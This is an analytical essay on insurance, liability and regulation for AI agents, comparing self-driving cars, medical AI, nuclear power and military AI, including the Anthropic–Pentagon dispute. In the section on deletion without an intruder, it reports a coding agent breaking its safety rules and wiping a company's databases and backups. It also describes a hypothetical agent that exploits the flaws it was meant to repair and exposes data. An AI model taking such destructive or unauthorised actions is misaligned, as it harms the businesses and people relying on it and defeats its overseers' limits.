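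| Loss frequency | Enough claims to learn from | There is little data so far |
| Information | Knowing nearly as much as the customer does | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage their AI |
| Premium | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes the price up, especially for small firms |
| Policy limit | A maximum payout high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
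| Public policy | Cover that society finds acceptable | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
| Law | Settled rules on what is legal and who is liable | Copyright, liability and AI law are all changing |

Jia and colleagues found the most serious problems with the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap. CSIS at one point lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, but the full Geneva Association report (2025) forecasts enough claims in the medium term. The report describes its ratings as subjective, and they apply to generative AI as a whole, while the furniture shop's actions differ a good deal from one another.

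For example, if the shop's agent gets 300 small refunds wrong every month, an insurer could estimate the cost within weeks. But the shop can easily bear a $12,000 loss, so it hardly needs insurance. It does need insurance against the deletion of its customer database, but that might happen once in several decades, so an insurer can learn almost nothing about the risk from the shop's own records. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, frequent minor failures didn't necessarily make firms more interested in insurance.

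The average loss is hard to use when a few losses are enormous. If 999 mistakes cost $1,000 each and one costs $1.5 billion, the average is about $1.5 million, and a fair premium depends almost entirely on how often the huge loss occurs. CSIS gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. It exaggerates the difficulty by attributing both to AI that confidently produces false content. A copyright settlement has little in common with a wrong answer about air fares, and an insurer could price the two separately, as it does car crashes and warehouse fires.

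The information gap causes two problems. The first is moral hazard, in which customers take less care once somebody else will pay. The shop might truthfully tell its insurer that an employee approves large refunds, but the employee might stop reading them a month later. The second is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of all shops are careful and expect to lose $5,000 a year, while the other half expect to lose $25,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge about $15,000. Careful shops then have a reason to leave, and if they all do, the insurer has to charge the rest $25,000.

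In the Geneva Association's survey, firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance than other firms. According to CSIS, a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market found that insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI and often didn't know whether a customer used it.

### Exclusions in some policies, new cover in others

Many policies don't mention AI because insurers wrote them before businesses used it much. Such a policy may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced in, which the industry calls "silent" cover. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover.

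In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover claims by outsiders for injury, property damage, defamation and some breaches of privacy. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that form CG 40 47 excludes all of these claims when the harm arises out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes defamation and similar claims but keeps cover for physical harm, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to liability for products and completed work.

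Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer that a wardrobe needn't be fixed to the wall, and it falls on him. CG 40 47 would exclude his injury claim, but CG 40 48 would not. Neither form makes much difference to the shop's mistaken refunds or its haulage contract, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses of that kind. The forms are more likely to affect the customer whose address leaked, if she makes a privacy claim that the policy would otherwise have covered.

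The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, known in the trade as "absolute", that removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer sues the shop over a badly measured kitchen and alleges that AI did the measuring, the insurer could refuse to pay even if an employee had measured it with a tape. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says that absolute exclusions have appeared in some policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans.

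State regulators have mostly allowed insurers to add exclusions. CSIS, citing The Information, reports that they had approved more than 80% of requests by April. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Neither figure measures how many policies contain an exclusion. The ISO exclusion is optional (Jones Day, *“A-Eye” On Coverage*, 2026), and AIG told regulators it had no plans to use the exclusion it had filed. By November, however, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) was warning insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

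Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. This cover often has a low sublimit, so a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents didn't reverse this. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), based on interviews with eight executives and with analysts, found in late August that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied to agents rather than excluding them. The insurer QBE said its cyber policies still covered losses when AI led to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers were discussing exclusions for a single model failure that harms many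 organisations, and some might not count a costly decision by an agent as a cyber loss if the agent was working as designed. ISO had already begun drafting exclusions for AI agents in July, days before OpenAI's disclosure.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest in keeping exclusions narrow because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the Berkley wording suggests that Doyle is right.

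### A deletion with no intruder

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live databases of the company PocketOS and their backups in nine seconds. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent broke its safety rules and used an access token with too many permissions. Nobody had attacked PocketOS, and there was no malicious software.

Cyber policies typically cover an intrusion or other security event. If a criminal had stolen the token and deleted the databases, PocketOS would have had a familiar kind of claim. When a company's own agent does the same damage with a valid token, the insurer can argue that no security event took place. The company's other policies may not cover the loss either, because general liability covers harm to outsiders and professional liability may now exclude AI.

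Giving an agent more autonomy can make cover less certain. When an agent only drafts a deletion command, an employee still has to run it, and insurers have long experience of employees' mistakes. But an agent that runs the command itself may fit none of the categories in the policy. CSIS mentions advice that security chiefs check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

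Claims Journal describes a harder case, in which a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through other systems and exposes private data. The agent had permission to enter the network but not to do everything it did there. Whether the insurer pays could depend on exactly when the agent's access became unauthorised, and the company may never have defined that point.

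### What an exclusion leaves undecided

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States because many businesses can't do what they can't insure. But an exclusion doesn't specify which actions need a human. Under Berkley's wording, the insurer could refuse a claim for a deleted database whether the agent acted alone or three managers approved the deletion. The insurer gives the shop no credit for requiring approval, so the shop's only incentive to require it is to avoid losing its own money. That incentive is weak if the shop couldn't pay for the whole loss.

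An exclusion also can't deter a firm from automating if the firm doesn't know about it. Lucas warns that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) interviews Erin Kenneally, who says many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she benefits if people worry about this, but her claim is plausible for any small firm that renews its policy without rereading it.

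Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to start selling a more useful kind of policy on 1 January 2027. National Law Review says it is designed for small and medium-sized American businesses whose AI exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. It could, for instance, pay for misdirected transactions. The words "required approval" imply that somebody has already decided which actions need approval. If the customer makes that decision, the policy gives the customer a reason to write the boundary down, since it would otherwise be hard to show that the agent had crossed it. Cowbell would choose the boundary only if it also made particular approvals a condition of cover.

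### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so it can operate safely with fairly modest reserves.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it costs each of them $1 million. The insurer's expected cost is still $10 million a year. But it pays nothing in a year without the fault and owes $1 billion in a year with it, which would bankrupt it if it held only $20 million.

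Policy limits don't protect an insurer from many customers claiming at once, because they cap only what it pays each customer. Suppose a faulty update made an AI agent delete the customer databases of 2,000 furniture shops, and each shop lost $600,000. Every claim would be below a $1 million limit, but together they would cost the insurer $1.2 billion. If each shop paid $15,000 a year, the insurer would need 40 years of premiums from all of them to cover the claims.

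Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Some insurers have responded by excluding events in which one AI failure affects many customers. With that exclusion, the shop would not be covered for such a failure, even though it had done nothing unusual and could have done little to prevent it.

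In this situation, an insurer that covers many users of one model might want human approval for an action that each shop, considering only its own risk, would sensibly automate. If an employee at each shop had to approve the deletion of a database, and half of them refused, the total loss would fall to $600 million. The first employee to notice the problem could also warn the software firm before the others approved the deletion.

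Policy limits matter more for large individual losses. The specialist policies on sale pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google over false statements in its AI-written search summaries. A smaller firm with a $50 million policy that lost such a case in full would have to pay more than $60 million itself. OpenAI has reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but CSIS says the claims against the company run to billions.

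These comparisons overstate the shortage for most deployers. Plaintiffs often win much less than they ask for, and Anthropic's copyright settlement didn't arise from anything an agent did without approval. A furniture shop would rarely need even $25 million in coverage. But for the electricity network in the earlier example, even the largest of these policies is far too small for a human check to be worth the cost to the insurer.

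### The record of regulation by insurance

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can act as private regulators, sometimes better than governments. Insurers have claims data, they can reward safe customers with lower premiums, and competition gives them a reason to find cheap ways of preventing losses. Still, an insurer that can afford the losses may do little to prevent them.

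Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also study insurance law, replied in 2022 that insurers reduce risk much less than this theory predicts. One reason is that research on prevention is expensive and easy to copy. If an insurer spends $1 million finding out how many approval requests an employee can review before she stops reading them, its competitors can copy the limit for free once it appears in a policy. An insurer can also stay profitable without making anyone safer, by raising premiums when claims increase.

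Cyber insurance is a good test because officials once had the same hopes for it. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe a meeting the Department of Homeland Security held in 2012 to help the market grow. The department expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked and to spread those measures through discounts faster than government could pass rules.

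The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry and gave little weight to its security. They relied on questionnaires because inspecting a large firm's systems was slow and expensive. A firm could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers also lacked good data, since many attacks went unreported and attackers kept changing their methods. They did not expect the surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and had to raise premiums sharply.

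Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives cyber insurers more credit, saying their caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes required it, but doubt that they could ensure customers maintained it properly. Both accounts can be right, because insurers are probably good at spreading a few simple controls but poor at checking whether customers use them well.

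If so, an insurer could enforce an approval step for deletions, because it can ask to see the software setting. Ensuring that the person approving them was paying attention would be much harder. Cyber insurers' existing checks may not help much either. Kenneally says standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require AI companies to report harm and undergo audits, without waiting for insurers. Abraham is more optimistic about the insurance market. In May 2026 he and Catherine Sharkey, another law professor, argued that worries about whether insurers can cover AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", partly because existing policies already pay some AI claims. This is consistent with his earlier scepticism, since insurers might learn to cover AI losses without preventing many of them.

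### Data, verified controls and a federal backstop

Like Htin, CSIS wants a central database of AI incidents. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, run it. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some legal protection, but they would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. The proposal is based on a system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses.

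The reports alone can't show insurers how often AI fails, although CSIS expects them to. If companies report 500 wrongful deletions, an insurer still needs to know whether agents made 50,000 deletions or 50 million. The database would be more useful if companies also reported how many actions of each type their agents took, which model they used and whether a human approved each action. Insurers could then compare losses with and without approval, which would give them a factual basis for offering a discount. The figures would need constant updating as models changed.

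An independent verification organisation, or an auditor using a standard such as AIUC-1, could narrow the information gap by checking controls that the insurer can't see. CSIS favours this approach, though its paper had funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of verification organisations. Verification would help an insurer tell the shop with $5,000 of expected losses from the one with $25,000, and so slow the loss of careful customers. But a new model can make the check out of date. Bloomberg Law also notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, so an update could leave a shop uninsured until the insurer approves it.

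Even with better data and verification, insurers could not afford a huge correlated loss, so CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, in which the government pays for losses too large for private companies. It prefers a layered design like that of the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. The AIUC report sketches a version in which private companies would pay roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe, and an industry-funded pool would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would pay nothing toward the $1.2 billion loss from deleted databases, but would pay $19.5 billion of a $40 billion loss.

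The law would have to define what counts as a catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in losses, and did not settle until January 2024. An AI backstop could cause similar disputes over whether thousands of losses came from one fault or several. Schwarcz and Wolff say that cyber insurers have also asked for a backstop, and that it has never been clear which losses the government would cover or what it would require in return.

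A company that expects the government to pay for the worst losses has less reason to prevent them. CSIS overlooks this when it says the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred. The industry's own layers of coverage reduce the problem, but a builder deciding whether to risk a $100 billion disaster would still ignore most of the cost. Congress could make protection conditional on human approval for the few actions that could cause a loss that large. Underwriters could help identify those actions, but Congress would decide which ones need approval.

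## Who decides in driving, medicine, nuclear power and weapons

If authority should pass from builders to regulators as the possible harm grows, we should see that pattern in fields that have dealt with dangerous machines for longer, such as self-driving cars, automated eye screening, nuclear reactors and autonomous weapons. In each field, someone proposes what the machine may do without a human, someone approves it, someone can change it later, and someone pays when something goes wrong.

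### A driver who needn't watch

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the best-known scale of automation in cars. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and nobody has to watch, but someone must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions, but it can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

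The manufacturer decides which level of driving automation a feature is designed for, and the scale gives nobody else the power to overrule that decision. American carmakers also certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls, although some states require a permit for driverless cars.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a yes-or-no test. A car passes if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. A feature that needs someone to watch counts as driver assistance, and the driver remains responsible. A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak system approved by asking a driver to supervise it, which makes sense because people supervise such systems badly.

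The manufacturer proposes a feature, and the transport secretary, a minister who answers to Parliament, decides whether to authorise it. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must specify how people turn the feature on and off, where and in what circumstances it may operate, and whether someone in the car must be able to take control. The minister could allow a car to drive itself on motorways in dry weather but not in towns. Authorised cars must also be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

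The person who could take control of the car but isn't driving is the "user-in-charge". The Act protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives, though they must take over if the car properly warns them. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, probably the manufacturer or software developer, has to keep the car up to standard. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone. But the safety driver in the Uber crash wouldn't have qualified for the protection, because her job was to watch the road.

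The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the company breaks the conditions, the car commits a traffic offence, or the car no longer passes the test. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the government can temporarily suspend an authorisation if it merely suspects one of these problems.

When a self-driving car causes a crash, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It may limit what it pays an insured owner who is hurt because he knowingly made forbidden software changes or ignored an update he should have known was critical to safety. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that when the responsible companies break the rules, the government can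 order them to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

Nobody knows yet how well this will work, because much of the system still depends on detailed regulations. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government aimed to implement it fully in 2027.

### One diagnosis, one question

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the system decides whether she needs to see an eye specialist.

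The evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same patients, and expert readers judged those images without seeing the system's answers. The system's answers could be fully compared with the readers' judgments for 819 people.

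| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| System detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| System did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

An eye specialist examines everyone the system refers, so a person will catch the 65 false alarms. Nobody checks the 581 people it cleared, although 25 of them (4.3%) had the disease. The system therefore acts alone when it clears people, even though a mistake there could lead to someone losing their sight.

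Authorising this was still reasonable, because fewer than half of American patients with diabetes got the recommended eye examinations. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists detected 33% to 73% of cases against the same standard. The system detected about 87%, including 37 of the 38 patients with disease that threatened their vision. In ordinary use, a smaller share of the patients it cleared would probably have the disease, because the trial recruited extra people at high risk.

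Abràmoff founded IDx, the system's maker, which funded the trial. The FDA advised on the trial's design and what would count as success. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end, so the company couldn't adjust the system to suit the patients. The measured detection rate beat the 85% target, but its statistical uncertainty range was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be slightly below the target.

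The FDA's permission covers only adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. When the photographs aren't good enough, the system gives no diagnosis. This happened to 33 patients in the trial, ten of whom had the disease, so someone has to make sure such patients see a specialist. The system also failed to flag six of the 11 patients with enlarged optic disc cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it isn't designed to look for them. An ophthalmologist might have noticed them in the same photographs.

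A maker normally needs new FDA clearance before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also let makers submit a plan for future changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study for a version of the eye-screening system that uses a cheaper handheld camera. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran the study with patients at eight sites in 2023, with advice from the FDA.

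The maker also accepts liability for the system's diagnoses in its contracts, so the doctor's office doesn't have to. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 paper, calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". It puts the cost on the party that can improve the software, in line with Calabresi's view. It suits a system whose error rate the maker has measured, but a builder would find it much harder to accept the same liability for an agent that customers can use for anything.

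### Reactors and their insurers

An American company that wants to run a nuclear reactor proposes operating limits, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve as part of the licence. Only people licensed by the NRC may operate the controls. But NRC rules also require a protection system that acts automatically when the reactor goes outside safe limits. This system can shut the reactor down without human approval, but the operators must decide to restart it.

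The furniture shop could use the same principle. Its agent might freeze a suspicious refund on its own but need an employee to release the money. A wrongly frozen refund annoys a customer for a day, whereas the shop may never recover a wrongly paid one.

The company that runs a nuclear reactor can change equipment or procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change doesn't affect the licence's technical limits and increases the risk of an accident by no more than a minimal amount. The company has to record its reasoning, which NRC inspectors can read. A bigger change requires an amendment to the licence. In an emergency, a senior licensed operator can approve a departure from the licence if it is immediately necessary to protect the public.

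Insurers inspect reactors too. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that provides liability cover, sends its own engineers to the plants, and their findings can affect the premium. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, inspects for risks to the plant itself. These inspections give operators a financial reason to run their plants well, but insurers can't license a reactor, and operators must still meet the NRC's requirements.

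The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides two layers of compensation for the public after a nuclear accident. The first is $500 million of private insurance, which the operator buys for each reactor site, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors contribute to an industry pool. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum contribution at about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors covered, or about $15 billion in total. The law allows a 5% surcharge for legal costs, which brings the two layers together to just over $16 billion. According to the American Nuclear Society, owners would pay their contributions in annual instalments, and the amounts rise with inflation every five years.

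The Act caps the industry's liability at that total. If an accident did $40 billion of damage, roughly $24 billion would be left uncovered, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should pay it. The operator that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor into the pool than any other operator. Operators still have strong reasons to be careful, because one that caused such an accident would lose its reactor and perhaps its licence.

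The insurance pool gives reactor owners a reason to care how other companies run their plants. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams of experienced staff review each other's plants. The insurance pool that AIUC and others have proposed for AI might similarly give builders a reason to care which actions their competitors' agents can take without approval.

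### Reviewing a weapon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, writes its own rules for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 version requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

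A branch of the military that wants such a weapon generally needs the agreement of three senior officials before developing it, and again before using it. Two of them, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy, take part in both reviews. The third is an under secretary responsible for research at the first review and for procurement at the second. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises, because a missile could arrive before anyone gave approval. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

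The reviewers are senior enough to refuse a weapon, and they don't belong to the unit that wants it. But they work for the same department, which can rewrite the directive, although Congress requires it to report any changes. This is a more serious version of the arrangement in SB 833, under which a California agency's own staff would have decided whether its AI needed prior approval.

Hardly anyone has a legal duty to pay for the harm a weapon does, so its builder and user have little to fear from lawsuits even when the harm is great. American law protects the government from claims over combat in wartime, and a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects many contractors that build equipment to the government's specifications. The military sometimes makes voluntary payments to victims or their families.

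### A supplier's limits

In 2026 the department fought with Anthropic over whether a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model can set its own limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

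Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It said Claude couldn't yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. It objected to mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. A builder's knowledge of its own model supports the first argument, though the department could run its own tests. The second is a judgement about what the law should allow, and building Claude gives Anthropic no special authority to make it.

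Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons, but the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no wish to develop ones "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic and the department disagreed about who could change that policy. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the department could change it alone, because no American law bans autonomous weapons.

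Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues against supplier limits in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says the military faces uncertainty during operations if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. The problem is real if the supplier can intervene during an operation. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander who had to do that would be sharing a military decision with people no voter had chosen. A limit written into the contract beforehand is easier to defend because the department can read it and choose another supplier.

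On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive to say the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording.

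The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she permanently blocked the designation challenged in her court.

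The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way. It refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

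On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

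The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the department had it. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, and worried that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. These positions can be reconciled, because a builder can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, and the refusals remain even if the builder has no further access. The department can test for these refusals before relying on the model, but it may not find them all.

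Neither ruling lets a supplier decide how the military uses AI. Even Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that others had never raised its concerns. One builder's refusal therefore does little to stop the department unless its competitors refuse too. The courts are deciding how far the government may penalise a builder for refusing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor must now accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. If she is right, fewer builders will propose limits, including limits based on faults that only they know about.

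### What changes as the danger grows

| Field | Who proposes the boundary | Who must approve it | Who can move it later | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars (UK) | The manufacturer | The transport secretary | The transport secretary | The car's insurer, which may then claim from the manufacturer |
| Eye screening (US) | The maker | The FDA | The maker, within a plan the FDA has approved; otherwise the FDA | The maker, under its contracts |
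| Nuclear power (US) | The operator | The NRC | The operator, if the added risk is minimal; otherwise the NRC | Private insurers, then all reactor owners, up to a cap |
| Autonomous weapons (US) | A branch of the military | Senior defence officials | The department | Usually nobody has a legal duty to |

A public official has to approve the machine in all four fields, including eye screening, where one mistake harms one patient. Authority therefore doesn't move steadily from builders to regulators across these fields, and the size of a single loss matters less than the theory in the earlier sections suggests. There is a good case for checking eye-screening software beforehand, even though no single error would bankrupt the maker, because patients can't judge the software for themselves and lost sight can't be restored.

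Four fields are too few to establish a general rule, especially when governments already regard all of them as dangerous. Driving also shows that similar risks don't always lead to similar rules, evidently because history and politics matter too. A car that misreads a junction is as dangerous in Texas as in Kent, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while British law will require a minister's approval for self-driving ones.

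Payment depends more on the size of the possible loss. A car's insurer can pay for a crash and the eye-screening company can pay for a missed diagnosis, but the nuclear industry's liability is capped at about $16 billion, and victims of a weapon usually have no claim. This fits Shavell's conditions for preferring regulation to liability, and it means reactor safety has to depend more on licensing.

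For weapons, the state decides which actions need a human, and no independent body regulates those decisions. The department that wants the weapon also approves it, and mostly avoids the consequences of mistakes. Moving a decision from a company to the government protects outsiders only if the officials who approve the machine don't also gain from using it.

Governments decide what the machines may do in all four fields. Insurers pay for car crashes and inspect reactors, which gives them influence over how carefully people operate the machines, but they don't approve the machines themselves. If insurers decided which AI actions need a human, they would have more authority over AI than they have over any of these machines.

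### Tasks that nobody can list

The eye-screening system does one task, and its makers could test it on 819 people because every test case was much like the job it would do. An agent's work is more open-ended, and the furniture shop might use the same one to answer complaints, renegotiate a delivery contract and rewrite the product catalogue in one day.

If a regulator wanted 800 test cases for each of 200 kinds of action, the builder would need 160,000 cases and would have to rerun them whenever it replaced the model. The builder can run many of these tests quickly in software, without recruiting patients. But the tests would miss the same problems as other artificial tests. Criminals will also keep looking for new messages that fool the agent, whereas diabetic retinopathy doesn't change in response to the software that screens for it.

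A regulator could make the problem smaller by approving one use at a time, much as the British minister can approve a car for motorways only. The software firm might seek permission for its agent to issue refunds of up to $500 to the original payment card. The firm would have to show how often the agent makes mistakes and disable everything else the agent could do with money. A refund feature is much easier to test than a general-purpose agent, though it would be less useful to the shop.

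The military's rules show what can go wrong without such a restriction. The directive applies to particular weapons, while an "all lawful uses" contract covers everything a general-purpose model might do, including untested uses. If the model ranks targets and an officer approves each attack, the system might not need senior review, because a human makes the final choice. The same reasoning would apply even if the officer approved nearly every recommendation in a few seconds, although the model would then be making most of the decision.

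Frequent updates are less of an obstacle than they seem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Claude models that the department uses don't change after delivery, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Civilian customers could also insist on a fixed model, though they would wait longer for improvements. A compromise could follow the FDA's advance plans. The software firm could get advance permission to raise the refund limit from $500 to $700 if the agent made errors in fewer than 1% of 3,000 reviewed refunds, but would need new approval to change the underlying model.

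Britain requires one named company to answer for each self-driving car, and a similar rule would be useful for AI agents. When an agent issues a mistaken refund, the AI laboratory, the software firm and the shop can each blame the other two. A law could require one of them to accept responsibility before the agent starts work. For refunds, that would probably be the software firm, because it can prevent faults in the product at the lowest cost.
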